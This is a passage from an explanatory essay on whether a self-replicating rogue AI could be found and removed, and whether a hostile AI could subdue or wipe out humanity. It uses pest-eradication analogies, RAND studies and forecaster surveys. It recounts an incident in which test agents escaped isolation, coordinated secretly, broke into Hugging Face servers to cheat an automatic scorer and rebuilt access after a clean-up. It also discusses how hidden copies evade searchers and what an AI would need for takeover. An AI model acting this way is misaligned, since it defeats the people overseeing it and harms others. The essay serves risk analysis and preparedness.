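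The numbers in this example are invented. A rogue AI has 1,000 copies, and each starts a new one every ten days on average. Searchers inspect most of the hardware and shut down copies there after five days on average, so each copy there starts 0.5 new ones on average (R is 0.5). But 20 of the copies are on hardware that nobody inspects. They run for 15 days on average before something else stops them, so their R is 1.5. New copies stay on the same kind of hardware, inspected or uninspected, as the copy that started them.

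| Day | Copies on inspected hardware | Copies on uninspected hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 133 | 39 | 172 |
| 40 | 18 | 76 | 94 |
| 60 | 2 | 148 | 150 |
| 120 | 0 | 1,092 | 1,092 |

On day 40 the searchers would report that the number of copies they can see had fallen by 98%, but by day 120 there would be more copies than at the start.

This happens only because the copies on uninspected hardware can keep finding more uninspected hardware. If 2% of all new copies ended up on uninspected hardware, no matter which copy made them, the overall R would be 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1.5, or 0.52, and the AI would die out. A few scattered uninspected computers are therefore less of a problem than a large cluster of them, for example in a country whose government refuses inspections.

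Stored weights would be harder to find than running copies. Weights on a disconnected drive use no power and send no messages, so searchers could not rule out a hidden copy, just as they cannot rule out a hidden vial of smallpox virus. If the developer had published the weights, as some companies do, thousands of people might have them.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI models on individual steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files. Results it published in 2025 showed that models could do many of the simpler steps and were improving quickly, but still failed at some of the harder ones.

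These tests took place in simplified environments, without defenders trying to stop the model. Success at separate steps doesn't mean that a model can complete all of them in a row. A model with an 80% chance at each of five steps would complete the sequence about a third of the time. But ten independent attempts would give it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, unless early failures alerted someone. Models have become much more capable since 2025, so the results probably understate what current ones can do.

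### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

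The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
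| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert about separate activity prompts OpenAI to investigate |
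| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version of the model |

The agents apparently never left OpenAI's hardware. Their commands and scripts ran on outside machines, including 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, but OpenAI's account of the attack does not describe any copying of the models' weights elsewhere. OpenAI also launched all the agents itself, so R, the number of further copies each copy started, was zero. The group grew because newly launched agents discovered the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat. An AI trying to spread might behave very differently.

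Even so, the incident gives some idea of how quickly people respond. Once the agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level control over several groups of servers. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in to its own agents, and another nine to shut down the last version of the model it found. An AI that started with one copy on 11 July and doubled every day would have had about 500 copies by 20 July and 260,000 by 29 July, provided it could find enough hardware.

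The attack was already subsiding when OpenAI found out about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face's staff then shut out the rest. OpenAI's containment measures did not end the attack, although they may have prevented another.

An earlier clean-up had failed. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service they had taken over, which also wiped their message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again and had a new board. The main model was partly trained while agents had a message board and internet access, so it had probably learned to look for both, and the clean-up did not change the model's habits. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service.

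Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In a shorter account, OpenAI says that the leaders handling the 5 July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring finds worrying behaviour, and believes this would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring knowing what had happened.

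Staff overlooked one version of the model until 29 July, by which time OpenAI had already reported that the whole family was shut down. They missed it even though OpenAI owned the hardware and had every right to inspect it. People searching for copies on other people's computers would have neither advantage, which suggests they would be more likely to miss some.

### Electromagnetic pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AIs

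In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considered what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He looked for measures that it could take alone, at short notice and with global reach, and examined three.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Even then, a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulse would be more likely to damage power grids, which people also need. Other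 nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. But there is no central switch, and Vermeer thinks each way of doing it has serious weaknesses:

- **Routing:** The US government would need control of most of the large companies that carry traffic between networks, and most of these are probably outside the United States.
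- **Domain names:** Twelve organisations, nine of them in the United States, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Most lookups would fail within about a day of a shutdown, but an AI might not need the names.
- **Physical connections:** More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables link the world's networks. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it.

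An internet shutdown would limit the AI's spread but not remove any copies, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate. A partial shutdown could still help by slowing replication. In the earlier illustration, doubling the time a copy needs to start another, from 10 days to 20, would cut R on uninspected hardware from 1.5 to 0.75. But the 20 copies there would take about six months to fall to one. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers would struggle to operate for that long without normal internet access.

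The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power it needs, while others would search for its copies and delete them. Like sterile male flies, the programs that delete copies would look for the last survivors themselves. They could also run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to hardware it could seize.

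Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. Restrictions strict enough to keep a hunter program under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. If people lost control of the hunter, they would have a second self-spreading program to remove.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention is therefore essential. But this doesn't show that removal is impossible, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network. He also says that countries would have more options if they had planned together beforehand. The smallpox and rinderpest campaigns succeeded through thousands of local actions in countries that had agreed to cooperate, rather than through a single worldwide action.

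### Who is attacking?

Local measures require someone to know what to switch off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems has just killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.

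The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. Doing both would be very hard. The players identified some steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

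A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents were behind the attack and had spread through computer systems around the world. They wanted to identify, track and shut down compromised machines, which is close to what smallpox teams did with outbreaks. But they believed the United States had neither a plan nor the means to do this. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could get the companies that ran them to switch them off in time. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage.

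The exercise can't be used to estimate how likely such a crisis is, because its designers decided in advance that the AI would spread. After a week, they also told the players who the attacker was, and a real government might have to wait longer. In the Hugging Face incident, it took nine days to identify the attacker even though one of the two companies investigating was running it.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers agree on response procedures in advance and rehearse them, and that governments keep better track of computing resources. A year later, on 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents probing the company's network and let the test continue. The paper also warns that containment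 may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

### Is suitable hardware scarce enough?

In *AI Replication* (2024), the American security researcher Chris Rohlf doubts that an AI could replicate widely. He points out that large language models need particular chips, so an AI could not run on just any computer it broke into. It could rent suitable computers with money it earned or stole, but the company renting them out could close its account. He also thinks AI will help defenders much more than attackers, because defenders can use it to find and fix the flaws that an AI would need to exploit.

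Some of Rohlf's argument is out of date. He wrote that no existing model could carry out sophisticated attacks in real time, and that securing AI agents was "fairly straightforward". AI agents have since carried out such an attack on Hugging Face, which casts serious doubt on his claim about security. But his point about hardware still holds. A script can run on almost any server, but a terabyte of weights would not fit in the combined memory of 60 ordinary laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Most computers that can run the largest models are in data centres, where their owners can inspect them and cut the power.

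This protection will weaken as powerful chips become more common, and if developers keep getting the same performance from smaller models. A model with 30 billion weights at half a byte each takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. A rogue AI that small could run almost anywhere, but it would be much less capable than the largest models. In several years, though, a desktop computer may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a data centre today. Defenders would also have better AI by then, but they would have many millions more computers to search.

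Before that happens, governments could record where the most powerful chips are, much as they track nuclear material. In the illustration, such a register would reduce the share of hardware that nobody inspects. It would do little about models small enough to run on ordinary computers.

### An arms race or a clean sweep

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AIs will probably escape and reproduce at some point, but doubts that this would be a catastrophe. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares escaped AIs to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without doing catastrophic damage. He expects well-behaved AIs to hunt down the escaped ones. He thinks this would fail only if a rogue AI improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

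Boudry also concedes that it would probably be very hard to remove such AIs completely. He quotes the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who argue that any containment measure that is not fully effective will favour the AIs best able to get around it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

This argument applies only if the copies differ from one another, because natural selection has little effect on copies with identical weights. Identical copies may also share a weakness, as with WannaCry, where registering one domain name stopped all the copies. Removal would be harder if the copies could change themselves or learn from what happened to others.

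An AI could also adapt deliberately rather than through selection. Mosquitoes took years of spraying to become resistant to DDT, but OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within two days of the rebuild that had closed the old one, and used the message board to share what they learned. A rogue AI might respond to a removal campaign as quickly, so a method that worked on the first thousand copies might fail on the next hundred. A campaign that hit all the copies at once, like the baiting of an island, would have a better chance, but searchers would first have to find them all.

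Defenders can adapt too, and they can share what they learn more openly. Boudry may well be right that they would keep a rogue AI's numbers down, but he describes control rather than eradication. People have lived for decades with computer viruses that are controlled but not eradicated, but a single surviving copy of a very capable AI might do far more damage than a single infected computer.

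## Whether a hostile AI could subdue or eliminate humanity

Humans are far more intelligent than rats and mosquitoes but have eradicated neither. A reader of the magazine The Argument used this to dispute the idea that a superior AI could get rid of humans, commenting on a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects such an AI to kill everyone. The reader wrote that people would be better off without *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, yet are nowhere close to eradicating it. AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, lists the similar objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it is not clear that elephants have dominated beetles.

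Intelligence cannot be enough by itself to eliminate a population, and a lot depends on the target. Another reader replied that intelligence matters most when the gap is large, but people have not eradicated mosquitoes despite an enormous gap.

### Rats, mammoths and people

People resemble rats in some ways, but in others they are more like the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

| Trait | Rats | Elephants and mammoths | People |
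|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest doubling time | About 3 months | About 10 years | About 20 years |
| Detection | Hard when they are scarce | Easy in open country | Easy for most, hard for a few |
| Range | Nearly worldwide | Large regions | Nearly worldwide |
| Response to attack | Individual wariness, inherited resistance | Wariness, which the young can learn | Planning, hiding, sharing information, fighting back |
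| Dependence on shared systems | Little | None | Heavy for most, slight for a few |

A rat population that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, so hunters have to kill about 94% of the rats annually to stop it growing. If a human population could grow by 3% a year, faster than the world's population has ever grown, extra deaths of about 3% a year would stop its growth. That is still more than five times the rate in the Second World War, which killed about 0.5% of the world's population a year, or roughly 75 million people in total.

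People would also recover slowly. The rats on Henderson Island took less than five years to recover from losing 99.9% of their number, but a human population growing by 3% a year would need about 230 years. A hostile AI that missed one person in a thousand would have generations to look for the survivors.

Most people depend on distant farms, power stations and transport. If those failed, many would die without anyone having to find them, which makes the first 90% of people more vulnerable than rats. But the people who depend least on this shared infrastructure, such as subsistence farmers and isolated tribes, often live in the places that are hardest to reach, so its failure would do little to make the last few people easier to eliminate.

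People can also work out what an attacker is doing and tell one another, though mostly over networks that an AI might monitor or cut. Unlike rats, however, some people might help a hostile AI, either for money or without knowing whom they were working for.

### Extinction without a campaign

North America lost most of its largest mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, towards the end of the last ice age. In 2001 the American palaeobiologist John Alroy published a simulation in *Science* showing how human hunters might have caused these extinctions. The hunters in his model multiplied slowly and killed animals at random as they met them. The model included no change in climate, and it correctly predicted survival or extinction for 32 of 41 species of large plant-eaters.

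Hunters like these avoid the usual problem that the last animals take the most effort to find. Suppose they kill 10% of the mammoths and 10% of the deer each year. The deer can increase by 30% a year, so they thrive and keep the hunters fed. The mammoths can increase by only 6%, so a population of 100,000 falls to a single animal in about 245 years. The hunters don't have to search for the last mammoths, because they come across them while looking for deer.

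The Australian ecologists Barry Brook and David Bowman showed in 2002 that the results of models of this kind depend heavily on how naive the prey are assumed to be. If prey quickly learn to fear people, hunting may not be enough to cause extinction. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer counted only 14 North American sites with good evidence that people had hunted any of the extinct mammals, and all 14 involved mammoths or mastodons. The climate was also changing, and a model that fits the extinctions without climate change doesn't rule it out as a contributing cause.

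Chris Johnson, another Australian ecologist, compared extinct and surviving mammals on several continents. He found in 2002 that slow breeding, rather than large size, put species at risk. The slow breeders that survived typically lived in forests and other closed habitats, and many lived in trees or were active at night, which kept them out of people's way.

People breed at least as slowly as mammoths did, but they can choose to hide. Whether they would hide in time depends on how soon they recognised the danger, so Brook and Bowman's point about naive prey also applies to people. Large numbers might not protect them for long. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

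Rats and mosquitoes are a biased sample. They are among the species that people have tried hardest to remove, and people are still trying because these species breed fast and hide well. A fair test of what a more intelligent species can do to others would also include those it wiped out unintentionally.

### Were people unable or unwilling?

The pest argument is weaker if humans could have eradicated mosquitoes but decided it was not worth it. The economist Joshua Gans takes this view of mosquitoes in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, where he says people still have them because they know the downsides of wiping out a species.

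Some of the record supports him. In 2024 the world spent less than 0.004% of its economic output on fighting malaria. Governments let most of their capacity to produce sterile screwworm flies disappear. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London eliminated caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae* with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a population because nearly all offspring inherit it. Doubts about its ecological effects and public consent have slowed work on releasing it.

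But lack of will does not explain every failure. Malaria persisted at Garki despite intensive treatment, the American fire ant campaign harmed wildlife and still failed, and New Zealand still has no way to clear its rats nationwide. With several times the money and no concern for side effects, people could probably have cleared far more pests with the tools they had, but not all of them.

A hostile AI might have better tools and fewer scruples than the people who run eradication campaigns, but it might also have less reason to eliminate its target. Gans argues that people would be little threat to a superintelligent machine unless it started a war with them, and that a patient one would find far more resources away from Earth than on it. This argument is about motive, so it does not rule out an attack by an AI that does regard people as a threat.

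### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who examined ways of countering a rogue AI, also led a 2025 study of whether an AI could cause human extinction. He describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

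The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusions:

- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction.
- **Pathogens:** They could not say whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves.
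- **Climate:** They considered this a true extinction threat, but it was unclear how an AI would help to bring it about.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. According to the study, a small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so people could die out long after the original attack.

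According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last condition matters because an AI would still have to deal with the survivors after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four conditions were missing, but that someone could plausibly build an AI that meets them all, perhaps by accident. Listing four conditions can make the outcome seem less likely than it is, because an AI capable enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others.

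Three scenarios also cannot cover everything an AI might do. The study is good evidence that destruction alone tends to leave survivors, but weaker evidence about an AI that could plan over decades and invent its own methods.

### What the forecasters thought

Many forecasters have doubted AI extinction for the same reason as Vermeer's team. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 "superforecasters", most of whom had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on various risks. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 3% chance.

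The sceptics pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand live in tribes with no outside contact. They argued that even an AI at war with humanity would have little reason to hunt them down, just as people have no reason to exterminate every raccoon. Others replied that an advanced AI might develop technologies nobody has thought of.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Part of the disagreement was about whether powerful AI would arrive. In a later survey, superforecasters who had given extinction a 0.225% chance raised it to 1% when told to assume human-level AI by 2070. Their estimate was still low, so they also doubted that such AI would cause extinction.

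After 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' view of how soon a dangerous AI might exist, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to find everyone in the Sahara.

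### After a loss of control there is no deadline

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on dangers to humanity, thinks RAND asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01%. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period it chose.

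The Dutch example understates the force involved. A large army had already invaded, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting, and Germany then needed troops and cooperative officials to hold the country for five years. An AI would have to do something similar in nearly 200 countries, several of which have nuclear weapons. But the general point is sound, because forcing a country to surrender takes far fewer deaths than eliminating its population.

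An AI with no deadline could also search repeatedly for survivors. Suppose people remain in 1,000 isolated communities, and each round of searching misses 1% of them at random. One round leaves about ten communities. After a second, there is a 90% chance that none remain. Eradication campaigns seldom get such easy second attempts, because rats multiply between rounds and donors lose patience. Human populations grow more slowly than rat populations, and an AI might keep searching for as long as necessary.

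As at Garki, however, the communities that escaped the first search would probably not be a random sample. They might be hiding where the AI's methods could not reach them. The AI would then need new methods, and it could have centuries to develop them, but it would have to stay in control for all that time.

The forecasters' estimates were also closer together over longer horizons. In a follow-up project in 2023, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median participant who was concerned about AI gave 20%. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the two groups gave 30% and 40%. The wider range of outcomes must account for some of this convergence, so the convergence only partly supports the Observatory's argument. The groups still disagreed about, among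 other things, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI.

### Who would keep the power on?

An AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too, according to AI Impacts. People run the power stations that supply its electricity, and people make the parts those stations need. The specialised chips it runs on last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires a global supply chain, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers. RAND's team similarly judged that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI relies on would almost certainly shut down.

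An AI might learn to do all this work itself. But it could not be sure of its skills without testing them, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its intentions. It might also persuade or force people with the right skills to keep working, which would mean retaining a large workforce in many countries.

The argument does not apply to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. It also leaves out some ways an AI could keep running for longer. If chips fail at random after six years on average, 1% would still work after almost 28 years, so an AI that needed only a small share of today's chips could run for decades on spares. It would still need electricity throughout, and people or machines to repair the equipment. Better robots would remove much of this protection, although robots with capable hands would still have to learn the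 skills.

### Subduing people

An AI that still needed human labour would have good reason to keep people alive. It might only want to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Eradication would fail if a thousand people survived by hiding in the mountains, but those survivors would hardly matter to an AI that only wanted to stay in control.

The closest parallel is probably the police operation that disabled the Emotet botnet before removing the malware. An AI could similarly try to stop people from organising without dealing with each person. But people would look for new ways to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did, whereas the infected machines could not.

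Subduing people also differs from controlling pests because people can surrender. They respond to threats, payment and persuasion, so an AI could rule many people while harming few of them. They can also pretend to submit. A health agency can find hidden malaria infections by testing people's blood, but an AI might have trouble identifying people who seemed obedient while preparing to rebel.

An AI would have to keep up its campaign against humans indefinitely, just as the sterile-fly barrier in Panama has to be maintained. It might be less likely than the backers of a malaria programme to run short of money or lose interest, but malaria programmes could restart after a lapse. An AI that overlooked one well-equipped group might not get another chance, especially if the group built a rival AI.

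### Eliminating people

An AI that killed everyone would no longer need to watch people, just as eradicating polio would end the need to control it. But the AI would have to reach the last survivors. Baiting a whole island at once is a partial parallel, because the rats have no time to learn to avoid the bait, but people who survived the first attack would know about it and could warn others. The smallpox campaign found scattered cases all over the world with the help of the people it was trying to protect, including schoolchildren and herders. They would be less willing to help an AI find their families if it wanted to kill them.

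RAND's team thought extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless someone intended it. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI already in control of the world could cause extinction without intending to. Its industry could expand until factories and power plants covered the land or the planet became too hot to live on. Remote people would then die even if the AI had never treated them as a threat, much as Alroy's mammoths died out because of hunters who could have lived on deer.

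Hiding would be no defence against this, so the difficulty of finding the last survivors, the main lesson of pest eradication, would no longer protect anyone. But this scenario assumes that the AI has already won, can maintain and expand its industry without people, and does not care about them at all. Sparing some people might take only a very small share of the resources such an AI controlled, so even a slight preference for keeping them alive could be enough, though nobody knows whether it would have one.
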